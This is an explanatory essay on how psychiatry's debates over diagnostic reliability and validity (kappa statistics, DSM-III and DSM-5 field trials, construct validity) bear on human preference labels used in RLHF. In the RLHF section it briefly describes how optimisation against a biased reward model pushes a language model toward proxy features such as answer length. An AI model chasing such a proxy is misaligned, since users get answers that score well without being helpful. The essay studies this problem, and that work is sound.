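# What psychiatry's debates over diagnostic reliability teach about human preference labels in AI training

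## Agreement, validity and the labels used to train language models

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called annotators, or raters, compare a model's answers and record which they prefer. Developers then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Each recorded judgment, whether a choice between two answers or a rating of a single one, is a preference label. Developers usually ask annotators to judge a named quality, such as how helpful or harmful an answer is.

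Psychiatry has worked with a similar kind of label for much longer. No laboratory test can establish whether someone has depression or schizophrenia, so a diagnosis depends on a clinician's judgment. For much of the twentieth century, clinicians often judged the same patient differently. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), with explicit criteria meant to increase agreement. Critics have argued that clinicians can agree on a diagnosis even if it doesn't correspond to a real condition.

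Preference labels raise the same question of what agreement shows. Suppose two annotators score pairs of answers for helpfulness, but both, perhaps without noticing, give the higher score to the longer answer. They will agree on every pair, and anyone who checks only their agreement will think the labels are excellent, even though they measure length rather than helpfulness.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result for the same case. Validity is the degree to which a label measures what people take it to measure. A construct is a property that a label should capture but that nobody observes directly, such as depression or helpfulness. The raters who score by length are perfectly reliable, but their scores are not a valid measure of helpfulness. Artstein and Poesio (2008) write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*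 that two observers of the same event "may well share the same prejudice while still ...". They still treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because when annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. Its trouble is that people agree by luck. Two annotators who toss coins to choose between answer A and answer B will agree about half the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

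kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which it did. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. It is the sum, over all possible labels, of the share of items to which the first rater gives the label multiplied by the share to which the second rater gives it.

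If two annotators each pick A half the time and agree on 73 per cent of pairs, roughly the rate in some published preference datasets, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Another two annotators judge whether each answer is acceptable. If each says yes 90 per cent of the time and they agree on 90 per cent of items, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The second pair agree far more often but have a slightly lower kappa. In a more extreme example from Artstein and Poesio, 95 per cent of items belong to one category, so chance agreement is 90.5 per cent and two raters who agree on 90 per cent of items do worse than chance.

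Kappa also depends on how much each kind of disagreement counts. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) gives a hypothetical example in which two raters sort 200 cases into three categories. Observed agreement is 0.70, chance agreement is 0.475 and kappa is 0.429. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for less serious disagreements, is 0.508 for the same cases.

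Real diagnostic data show the same effect. Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996), in *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, compared diagnoses of substance dependence under the third and fourth editions of the DSM, using interviews with 370 people who used drugs or alcohol. They measured agreement between two sets of criteria rather than two clinicians, but the arithmetic is the same. For alcohol, they first looked at everyone who drank regularly, then only at people with at least one symptom of dependence. Agreement fell only from 86 to 85 per cent, but kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.44. The narrower sample excluded people with no symptoms, who are easy to agree about.

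Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa that are meant to be steadier when one label dominates. Langenbucher and colleagues tested two of the older ones, found them just as sensitive to the mix of cases, and recommended staying with kappa. A kappa therefore describes agreement among a particular set of raters on a particular set of cases. A preference dataset full of easy pairs, where one answer is fluent and the other is gibberish, will show higher agreement than a dataset of close calls, even if the same people label both. Skew is less of a problem for pairwise choices, because developers can shuffle which answer comes first and so keep the split near even. Kappa is then about twice the agreement rate minus one. Skew is a much bigger problem for a label like "harmful", which does not apply to most answers.

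Two other statistics are common in this literature. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits ratings on a numerical scale, is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated rather than from differences between raters or random error. Some versions ignore a constant gap between a harsh rater and a lenient one, while others count it as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both, since a difference between the two results is a sign of bias. This check can detect a bias that only one rater has, but not one that both share.

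Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with categorical or numerical ratings. In a worked example in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095.

Researchers often describe ranges of kappa as, for example, "fair", "moderate" or "substantial", but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language data, that the thresholds are not universally accepted. Medical researchers often want an ICC of at least 0.75.

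### Why low reliability limits validity

Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, treats every score as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average that the same procedure would give if one could repeat it for ever. (The name is a little unlucky. For the length raters, the "true score" is a flawless measurement of length.) The Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* sets out what follows. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, and

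reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

The correlation between observed scores and true scores is the square root of this fraction. Random error is also unrelated to anything outside the measurement, so an observed score can correlate with some outside measure only by way of the true score:

correlation of score with outside measure = √reliability × correlation of true score with outside measure

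Because the last term cannot exceed 1, the square root of a measure's reliability is a ceiling on its correlation with anything else. Lane's *Measurement* gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.81, which could correlate at most 0.90 with another measure, and only if that other measure were a perfectly reliable test of the same construct. Field trials of the fifth edition of the DSM found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression. The square root of 0.28 is about 0.53, so by this reasoning a single clinician's diagnosis could correlate at most 0.53 with the course of a patient's illness, the response to a drug, or any other outcome.

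Test theorists derived that ceiling for test scores, so applying it to kappa takes an extra step. When two raters say yes equally often, kappa for a yes-or-no label equals the ordinary correlation between their answers, and the ceiling applies. When their rates of saying yes differ, the ceiling is only a guide. The derivation also assumes that errors are independent of the outside measure. When a published correlation exceeds the ceiling, something has usually gone wrong. Lane cites a 2009 review by Vul and colleagues, who found many studies reporting correlations between brain activity and personality that were higher than the reliabilities of the two measures allowed. A careful look revealed serious flaws in how those studies had analysed their data.

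Low agreement is a problem because a noisy label cannot predict much, so developers and psychiatrists have good reason to increase agreement.

### Why high reliability guarantees nothing

Reliability limits how high validity can be, but it doesn't guarantee any validity. Raters who judge only by length have a reliability of 1, which permits a correlation of 1 with helpfulness. Their actual correlation with helpfulness is the correlation between length and helpfulness in that batch of answers, which could be 0.6, zero, or negative if the users wanted a quick reply.

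Raising reliability can make validity worse. Psychometricians call this the attenuation paradox, which *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* traces to work by Gulliksen in 1945. If every question on a fifty-question test correlated perfectly with every other, each person would pass all fifty or fail all fifty, and the test would sort people no more finely than one question does. Instructions for annotators can create a similar problem. Telling annotators to count factual errors and ignore everything else would probably raise agreement about which answer is more "helpful", since people can count errors more consistently than they can weigh tone, relevance and clarity. But the label would then leave out most of what makes an answer helpful.

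A common remedy for unreliable raters is to use more of them and average. Test theory has a formula for this too, the Spearman-Brown formula. If r is the reliability of one rater, then

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Starting from a kappa of 0.28, averaging the ratings of five raters gives a reliability of 0.66, and averaging those of ten gives 0.80. Averaging is therefore an easy way to compensate for a low kappa when the error is random.

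The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. The Personality Project's chapter uses an example to show why this matters. Students give their age ten times, tossing a coin before each answer and adding a year for heads or subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the average of each student's ten answers is close to the truth. If the students always added a year instead, the average would be a year too high no matter how many answers it included. Averaging more labels likewise doesn't remove the errors that annotators share.

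One can put numbers on the difference. Suppose each annotator's rating is the sum of three unrelated parts: the answer's helpfulness, a liking for length that all annotators have in common, and a private error. Let helpfulness and length contribute equal variance, and let the private error contribute twice as much as either. The correlation between any two annotators is then 0.50, and averaging has these effects:

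| Annotators averaged | Reliability | Ceiling (square root) | Actual correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Averaging helps at first because it removes errors particular to each annotator. After that, reliability keeps rising towards 1 while the correlation with helpfulness levels off at 0.71. With a hundred annotators, the label is almost perfectly repeatable, but about half of what it measures is length. Agreement statistics would not reveal this, because a shared taste for length raises agreement in the same way as a shared, accurate view of helpfulness.

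### Evidence that a label is valid

If agreement cannot settle whether labels are valid, other evidence is needed. The simplest is an external criterion, an independent fact that the label should match. For example, if an annotator says that a piece of code is correct, one can check by running it. A closely related kind of evidence is prediction. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but will use a block test if the scores predict who does the job well.

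Many constructs have no criterion that everyone accepts, a problem Cronbach and Meehl (1955) took up in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They describe a construct as a postulated attribute of people, assumed to show itself in how they do on a test. They point out that checking a test against a single standard may not help, because the standard may be no better than the test. Their example is a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity". The psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, and questioning reveals that the patient had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. The test looks at whether patients count the dots in a figure the psychologist shows them, which might be just as good or just as poor a sign of rigidity.

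Cronbach and Meehl instead ask what else should be true if the construct is real and the test measures it. A theory of anxiety, for example, connects it to sweating under threat, to friends' impressions of tenseness, and to differences between groups of patients. They call such a web of expected relations a nomological network, and the interpretation of a test gains support as these predictions are confirmed. Their model is the thermometer. People first had only a sense that some things felt hotter than others, and they accepted a column of mercury because it roughly tracked that sense. Agreement between observers on the readings was one of several other points in its favour. Samples of the same material also melted at nearly the same reading each time, and the kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands. By then nobody thought that touch should overrule the thermometer.

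Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. On this view, two annotators with the same instructions and the same screen are close to one method used twice. Validity needs convergent evidence that different methods of measuring the same trait give related results. It also needs discriminant evidence that the measure does not correlate too highly with things it is supposed to differ from.

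Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey in which schoolchildren rated one another. The ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82. But they correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty by the same method, and only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test's reliability was only 0.28, though the two measures of courtesy could still have correlated at up to about 0.48. A natural reading is that the children were reliably reporting how much they approved of one another. Ratings of helpfulness need the same two checks. They should agree with a quite different measure, such as whether users finished their task, and they should agree with it better than they agree with a word count.

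In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject much of this tradition. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. They consider correlations with other attributes irrelevant to validity and argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores.

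Whether the length raters' scores are valid can depend on which account is used. Suppose the longer answers in a batch are more helpful because the questions were hard and the short answers skipped steps. The raters' scores would correlate with helpfulness, agree with an expert's ratings and predict which users were satisfied, so much of the evidence Cronbach and Meehl call for would be favourable. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the scores would still not be valid, because helpfulness plays no part in producing them. One could show this by padding an answer with repetition and watching its score rise.

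In practice the two definitions are closer than they sound, because Cronbach and Meehl also recommended experiments that change one thing and retest, as well as direct study of how people arrive at their answers. The causal definition still seems more useful for preference labels, because training changes the answers, and a correlation that held among the old answers may not hold among the new ones. The definition's first condition, that a label can be valid only if the thing it measures exists, is also the one that causes the most trouble in psychiatry. It is not obvious that "major depression" is one thing, or that "helpfulness" is.

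### From preference labels to a trained model

The standard RLHF procedure has four steps, and disagreement between annotators can drop out at each of the last three.

1. Comparison. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write two or more answers. An annotator reads them side by side.

2. Label. The annotator records which answer is better. If only one annotator sees each pair, any disagreement goes unrecorded. If several do, the developer often makes a consensus label, a single label drawn from several people's judgments, and a majority vote of three to two then looks the same as a vote of five to nil. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of how the field uses human feedback, add that developers filter out or give less weight to items on which annotators disagree strongly.

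3. Reward model. The developer trains a second model to give any answer a score, r, that accounts for the labels. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

   probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 0.41 gives 60 per cent, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible.

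4. Optimisation. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Some disagreement can survive step 3. If the developer keeps all five votes in a three-to-two split, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.41, and its small size reflects the disagreement. But the developer can't tell from the gap what kind of disagreement it was. Five annotators who were each nearly indifferent could produce it, and so could three who firmly wanted A and two who firmly wanted B.

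Step 4 then magnifies even a small gap. For the usual form of the penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the original model's odds of giving A over B by exp(gap / β), where β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that was equally likely to give either answer would then give the majority's choice about 98 per cent of the time, even though the vote was only three to two. Training may not reach the ideal solution, but it pushes the model towards it.

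Ghafouri and colleagues say the procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the truth when annotators differ. They accept that these assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They are less reasonable for a word like "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will give the same labels when asked again, and so will look reliable, while measuring something other than what the developer intended.

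Cronbach and Meehl borrowed a test of validity from Gulliksen. If coaching pupils for an exam improves their schoolwork as well as their marks, the exam measures something worth having, but if it improves only their marks, the exam has poor validity. The test closely fits the last step of RLHF, where optimisation is a very intensive form of coaching and the reward model is the exam. A reward model trained on the two length raters would predict their labels on new pairs almost perfectly, and a language model trained against it would learn to write longer answers.

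## DSM-III: how psychiatry made agreement its goal

In the mid-1950s, psychoanalysts headed nearly every US psychiatry department, and they generally thought that formal diagnosis could harm patients. A few researchers still wanted to know how often two psychiatrists would give the same patient the same diagnosis. One of the more careful studies, *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 patients and choose from the standard list of diagnoses. The psychiatrists agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54 per cent of the patients, more than comparable studies had found.

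They probably disagreed less about the patients than that figure suggests. When both psychiatrists were certain, they agreed 81 per cent of the time. When they gave a second choice as well as a first, at least one diagnosis matched in 82 per cent of cases. The psychiatrists also rated how depressed each patient was on a four-point scale, and their ratings fell within one point of each other 99 per cent of the time. (Two people who picked points at random would manage that 62.5 per cent of the time, so the result is good but not as good as it sounds.)

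In the 1960s, the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued that mental illness was a myth, and some sociologists argued that diagnosis was a way for society to label people who misbehaved. These critics were questioning validity, which is more basic than reliability, but the researchers who set out to repair diagnosis concentrated on reliability. *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (Kirk and Kutchins, 1994) suggests they did so because low reliability limits validity, so it seemed to be the problem to solve first, and because it looked fairly easy to solve.

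### The 1974 reanalysis

The standard figures on diagnostic reliability come from *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss (1974). They took six earlier studies, which had reported agreement in different ways, and recomputed the results as kappas for 18 diagnostic categories. The kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss called reliability satisfactory only for mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism. They rated it no better than fair for psychosis and schizophrenia and poor for everything else, and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis was "not good".

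Psychiatry had no convention at the time for what counted as a good kappa, so Spitzer and Fleiss were free to choose their own words. Kirk and Kutchins matched the words to the numbers and found that the ranges overlapped. Categories that earned "poor" had kappas from about 0.1 to 0.6, those that earned "fair" from 0.3 to 0.7, and those that earned "satisfactory" from 0.6 to 0.9. A kappa of 0.60 could therefore have received any of the three. The philosopher Rachel Cooper (2014), in *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, reads the cut-off for "satisfactory" as 0.7 and points out that Spitzer and Fleiss cited nothing to support it. (Psychiatrists argued about the right standard again in 2012, over the field trials of the manual's fifth edition.)

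Kirk and Kutchins add that the same table could have justified a more favorable conclusion, since every category in every study did better than chance. That is true, but the worst categories could still predict little. By the square-root rule, a diagnosis with a kappa of 0.10 can correlate at most about 0.32 with anything else, including how the patient fares.

Spitzer and Fleiss opened their paper with the argument that justified the whole effort, that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". This is sound as a rule of thumb, but it makes a matter of degree sound like a yes-or-no question. Diagnoses with a kappa of 0.52 can still have a correlation of up to about 0.72 with what they are meant to measure. Spitzer and Fleiss added in the same sentence that a reliable system is not guaranteed to be valid, as the raters who judged answers by length showed.

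### How explicit criteria raise agreement

Psychiatrists in St Louis were already using the proposed solution, operational criteria, which are explicit lists of signs and thresholds for applying a label. In 1972 John Feighner, a trainee psychiatrist at Washington University, and five colleagues published such criteria for 14 disorders. A definite diagnosis of depression, for instance, required a low mood and at least five of eight further symptoms, such as poor appetite or weight loss, disturbed sleep, guilt and thoughts of suicide. Earlier manuals had offered only vague descriptions of many disorders.

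In *Clinical Criteria for Psychiatric Diagnosis and DSM-III*, Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1975) argued that the next edition of the DSM should have criteria of this kind. They had concluded that the largest source of unreliability was clinicians' use of different rules for including and excluding patients. They called this criterion variance and distinguished it from information variance, which arises when clinicians gather different facts. The text *Interviewing Methods* gives the example of one clinician who always talks to the patient's family and another who questions only the patient.

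Suppose a woman sees two psychiatrists in the same week. One asks mostly about her childhood and her marriage. The other calls her husband and learns that she has hardly eaten or slept for a month. Because the psychiatrists have different facts, they may well reach different diagnoses even if they share the same idea of depression. A structured interview, in which every clinician asks every patient the same questions, removes much of this difference in information.

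Now suppose both psychiatrists know everything about her, but one reserves the word "depression" for patients who have lost weight, while the other uses it for anyone who has been miserable for a few weeks. Better interviewing would not resolve their disagreement, but a rule that requires five symptoms out of eight would, because both psychiatrists would have to count the same symptoms and apply the same threshold. Exclusion rules settle cases in which two diagnoses compete, and duration rules settle others. Feighner and his colleagues, for example, required at least six months of symptoms for schizophrenia. Annotation guidelines serve a similar purpose for people who label the answers of language models.

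Some disagreement remains after all this, because the woman may describe her month differently on Tuesday than on Monday, and the psychiatrists still have to decide whether her tiredness is bad enough to count.

The criteria also leave open whether the people who meet them have the same condition. Feighner's group adapted their rule for depression, five symptoms out of eight, from a 1957 study by Walter Cassidy and colleagues, which had required six out of ten. When Cassidy was later asked how he had settled on six, he said it sounded about right. Feighner's group made several sensible changes to the list, such as dropping constipation, which is also common among people without depression. But they do not seem to have tested whether five out of eight was the right cutoff.

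Ninety-three different combinations of symptoms satisfy the rule "at least five of eight", and two patients who each have five symptoms may share only two. So two psychiatrists could agree that both patients have depression even if the patients had different illnesses.

The wish for agreement also affected which symptoms went on the lists. The group started its criteria for antisocial personality disorder from 19 items in an earlier study, but left out "lack of guilt" because they thought clinicians would find it too hard to judge reliably. Many psychiatrists would consider a lack of guilt central to the condition. Leaving it out may have been the right decision, but such decisions can raise reliability while lowering validity.

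### The field trials

Spitzer chaired the task force that wrote DSM-III, and his team tested drafts of the manual in two phases of field trials. They invited clinicians and researchers around the country to take part. Each volunteer found a colleague, and the two independently diagnosed several patients and sent in the results. The volunteers chose the patients themselves. The two clinicians rated the same interview for about a third of the patients and held separate interviews for the rest.

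*DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported the first phase of the trials, which covered 281 adults. The manual put clinical syndromes such as schizophrenia on one list, Axis I, and personality disorders and specific developmental disorders on another, Axis II. Agreement was higher on Axis I, and higher when the clinicians had shared an interview.

| Category (adults) | Phase and type of interview | Kappa |
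|---|---|---|
| All Axis I diagnoses | Phase One, joint | 0.78 |
| All Axis I diagnoses | Phase One, separate | 0.66 |
| All Axis II diagnoses | Phase One, joint | 0.61 |
| All Axis II diagnoses | Phase One, separate | 0.54 |
| All affective disorders | Phase One, separate | 0.59 |
| Major affective disorders | Phase One, separate | 0.65 |
| Major affective disorders | Phase Two | 0.80 |

A joint interview eliminates most information variance, because both clinicians hear the same answers. The drop from 0.78 in joint interviews to 0.66 in separate ones is therefore an estimate of how much agreement depended on hearing the same conversation, though a rough one, because the two figures come from different patients. Separate interviews are the better guide to practice, since a patient who gets a second opinion has to tell the story again.

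The last three rows show why accounts of DSM-III give different kappas for mood disorders, which the manual called affective disorders. Cooper gives 0.80, the second-phase kappa for major affective disorders. The first-phase kappa was 0.65 for the same category and 0.59 for the whole group of affective disorders. If a reader compares DSM-III with a later manual, agreement on depression will seem to have fallen much further from 0.80 than from 0.65.

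Spitzer's team wrote in the manual that reliability for most classes of diagnosis was "quite good" and generally higher than under the first two editions. Many people considered the matter closed. In 1984 the psychiatrist Gerald Klerman wrote that the reliability problem had been solved "in principle".

Kirk and Kutchins reexamined the tables and found the results much less impressive. The kappas measured agreement on broad classes rather than on specific disorders. If one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other narcissistic personality disorder, they counted as agreeing completely. The first-phase results for children included six perfect kappas on Axis I, but three were based on one patient each, one on two patients and two on four. Average agreement fell from the first phase to the second in three of the four comparisons Kirk and Kutchins could make, so the rise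 for major affective disorders was not typical.

They also point out that nobody had tested DSM-III directly against an earlier edition. Without such a test, it is hard to say what the new criteria achieved. Spitzer, Forman and Nee themselves listed the criteria as only one of several possible causes of the improvement, along with changes to the classification and the separation of the two axes.

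Three decades later, the statisticians who worked on DSM-5 also criticized the 1979 trial. Clinicians had picked their own patients, and Spitzer's team had trusted them to work independently and to report every result. The statisticians warned that selection and weak blinding both tend to inflate kappa. They also noted that only three diagnoses had 25 or more cases, so the other kappas could have been too high or too low. They had a motive for these criticisms, since their own kappas were lower and people were comparing them with Spitzer's. But the study by Beck and colleagues suggests that selection alone could have had a large effect. Agreement in that study was 54 per cent for all patients and 81 per cent for patients whose diagnosis both psychiatrists were sure of. Nobody knows whether volunteers in the DSM-III trials tended to send in their clearer cases, but if they did, agreement would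 have risen under any manual.

A better test came in 1992, when Janet Williams and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DSM-III, published a study of its 1987 revision. They trained experienced interviewers at seven sites and had pairs of them assess 592 people using a structured interview. Kirk and Kutchins report that kappa averaged 0.61 among the 390 psychiatric patients, ranging from 0.40 to 0.86, and averaged 0.37 among the other 202 people. Part of that gap is probably because most disorders are rare outside clinics, which lowers kappa even when raters are equally careful.

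Kirk and Kutchins conclude that reliability had improved very little in thirty years. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Kendell and Jablensky, 2003) says that it improved dramatically, at least in research that used structured interviews. The numbers seem closer to Kirk and Kutchins's view. Highly trained interviewers with every available aid reached 0.61, against a mean of 0.52 in the older studies, though those studies differed in too many ways for an exact comparison. Ordinary clinics, where clinicians have less time and may choose a diagnosis with a patient's insurance in mind, probably improved less.

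### Reliability first, validity later

The St Louis psychiatrists had never thought that agreement was enough. Two years before the Feighner criteria appeared, Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, had set out five kinds of work needed to show that a diagnosis was valid:

1. describe the clinical picture
2. look for laboratory findings
3. separate the disorder from others
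4. follow patients over time
5. study their families

Psychiatrists came to use the term "validators" for this kind of evidence, which comes from outside the label and can be used to test it. Robins and Guze applied their method to schizophrenia and found that patients with a good prognosis differed from those with a poor one in both outcome and family history. They concluded that the "good prognosis" patients had a different illness rather than mild schizophrenia, and DSM-III later gave many such patients a separate diagnosis.

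A list of criteria completes only part of this programme, by describing a clinical picture and the other disorders to rule out. Laboratory, follow-up and family studies are still needed to show that the description corresponds to a real disorder. The St Louis group had begun that work for a few diagnoses. When they traced people who had met their criteria for hysteria six to eight years earlier, 90 per cent still had the same diagnosis. Among convicted criminals who had met the criteria for alcoholism, 74 per cent still had that diagnosis after eight or nine years.

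DSM-III included a great many diagnoses that had no such support, and it acknowledged this. The plan was to define every diagnosis clearly enough for clinicians to agree on it, and to let later research correct the definitions. This made sense because a family study of schizophrenia is hard to interpret if one hospital's "schizophrenia" is another's "mania". Kendell and Jablensky say that before the 1970s, researchers in different countries, and even in different centres within one country, used the word "schizophrenia" in different ways.

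Kendell and Jablensky credit the explicit criteria with giving clinicians and researchers a common language, teachers around the world the same definitions, and patients a way to look up what their diagnosis meant. The criteria also let researchers describe their subjects precisely enough for others to repeat a study. Many diagnoses are also useful because they help clinicians predict whether a patient will recover and which treatments are likely to work.

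But Kendell and Jablensky distinguish usefulness from validity. Spitzer and Fleiss had more or less equated them, defining validity as the usefulness of a classification for its purposes. Kendell and Jablensky call a diagnosis defined by a set of symptoms valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from other disorders and from normality. Many people should clearly have the condition, many should clearly not have it, and few should fall in between. Two people with a tape measure will agree almost perfectly on who is over six feet tall, and the category may be useful to someone who makes door frames, but it fails this test because height has no zone of rarity at six feet.

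By 2003 most attempts to find zones of rarity around psychiatric disorders had failed, although Kendell and Jablensky stress that researchers had made few attempts of the right kind. They also criticize the Robins and Guze validators for assuming that disorders were separate. Robins and Guze treated a higher rate of a disorder among patients' relatives as strong evidence that it was a distinct illness. But the rate would also be higher if the disorder shaded gradually into normality and relatives tended to fall at similar points on that continuum.

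Critics still argue that the second half of the plan, establishing validity, never happened. In May 2026 Ghaemi and Ruffalo wrote in *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* that psychiatrists in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses and that DSM-III expanded them to 292. They consider the other 278, about 95 per cent, invalid, and say the leaders of the 1994 and 2013 editions declined to make major changes. "Reliability has not led to validity", they write. They want any future system to put validity first, and Ghaemi has proposed criteria to replace the DSM.

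Ghaemi and Ruffalo's count is part of their argument, not an established tally. They attribute the 14 diagnoses to the Research Diagnostic Criteria, which Spitzer, Endicott and Robins developed during the 1970s, but 14 is the number in the earlier Feighner criteria, and the Research Diagnostic Criteria covered considerably more. A diagnosis that nobody has validated may still be valid. The validity of the 14 is also uncertain, since by Kendell and Jablensky's standard even schizophrenia had not yet qualified as a valid disease category. A more defensible charge is that psychiatrists went on using hundreds of definitions without the studies that were supposed to test them.

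The manual's wide use may have made those studies harder to do. Kendell and Jablensky describe how a diagnosis with an official name and a precise definition starts to seem like an explanation of the patient's symptoms, when it only summarizes them. Funders and journal editors also pressed researchers to select subjects by the official definitions. A researcher who studies only patients who meet the DSM definition of depression can't discover that a different definition would fit the causes better.

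## The DSM-5 field trials: why measured agreement fell

Before publishing the fifth edition of the manual, DSM-5, in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested the draft criteria in a much more careful trial than Spitzer's. The kappas were much lower, including 0.28 for major depression. The criteria for major depression were the same as in the fourth edition, so new wording could hardly explain the drop.

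### The design

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes a trial at 11 academic centres, seven for adults and four for children. Clinic staff filled in a screening form for each of the 7,789 patients who came in, and 2,246 took part. The researchers included patients with several conditions or confusing symptoms, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

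Two clinicians who had never met the patient interviewed them separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. The researchers picked the pair at random and told neither clinician about earlier diagnoses or the other's conclusion. The 279 clinicians included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and nurses, some still in training. They had about four hours of preparation, interviewed patients in their usual way, and then recorded symptoms on a computerised checklist.

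Such a trial needs many patients when a disorder is rare. If 5 per cent of a clinic's patients have the disorder, a simple random sample needs about 560 patients to contain the 28 cases that a precise kappa requires. The team used stratified sampling instead. They sorted patients into groups by existing diagnosis or symptoms, took extra patients from the rare groups, and weighted the results to match the clinic's real mix of patients. Even so, only 39 of the 60 planned tests, each of one diagnosis at one site, gave a usable kappa. The team counted a kappa as usable if its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was no wider than 0.5.

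### The results

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports kappas for 23 diagnoses, counting major depression and mixed anxiety-depressive disorder twice each, once for adults and once for children. On the trial's own scale, five were "very good" (0.60 to 0.79), nine "good" (0.40 to 0.59), six "questionable" (0.20 to 0.39) and three "unacceptable" (below 0.20). None reached 0.80, the threshold for "excellent".

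| Diagnosis (adults) | Kappa, sites combined | 95% interval | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.80, 0.75 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.69, 0.63 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 | 0.75, 0.34 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 0.76, 0.18 |
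| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | one site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | about 0 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 0.19, −0.04 |

The version of kappa used in this trial is the chance that the second clinician makes a diagnosis when the first has made it, minus the chance that the second makes it when the first has not. At the Houston site, about 36 per cent of patients had major depression, and kappa was 0.25. The second clinician therefore had about a 52 per cent chance of diagnosing depression if the first had, and a 27 per cent chance if the first had not. For PTSD at the same site, the two chances were 82 and 13 per cent.

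In Houston, 57 patients who completed both interviews had entered the sample as cases of depression because the clinic's staff had recorded them as currently depressed. For 29 of them, neither new clinician diagnosed depression. Some patients may have improved in the meantime, but it seems unlikely that half of the 57 had.

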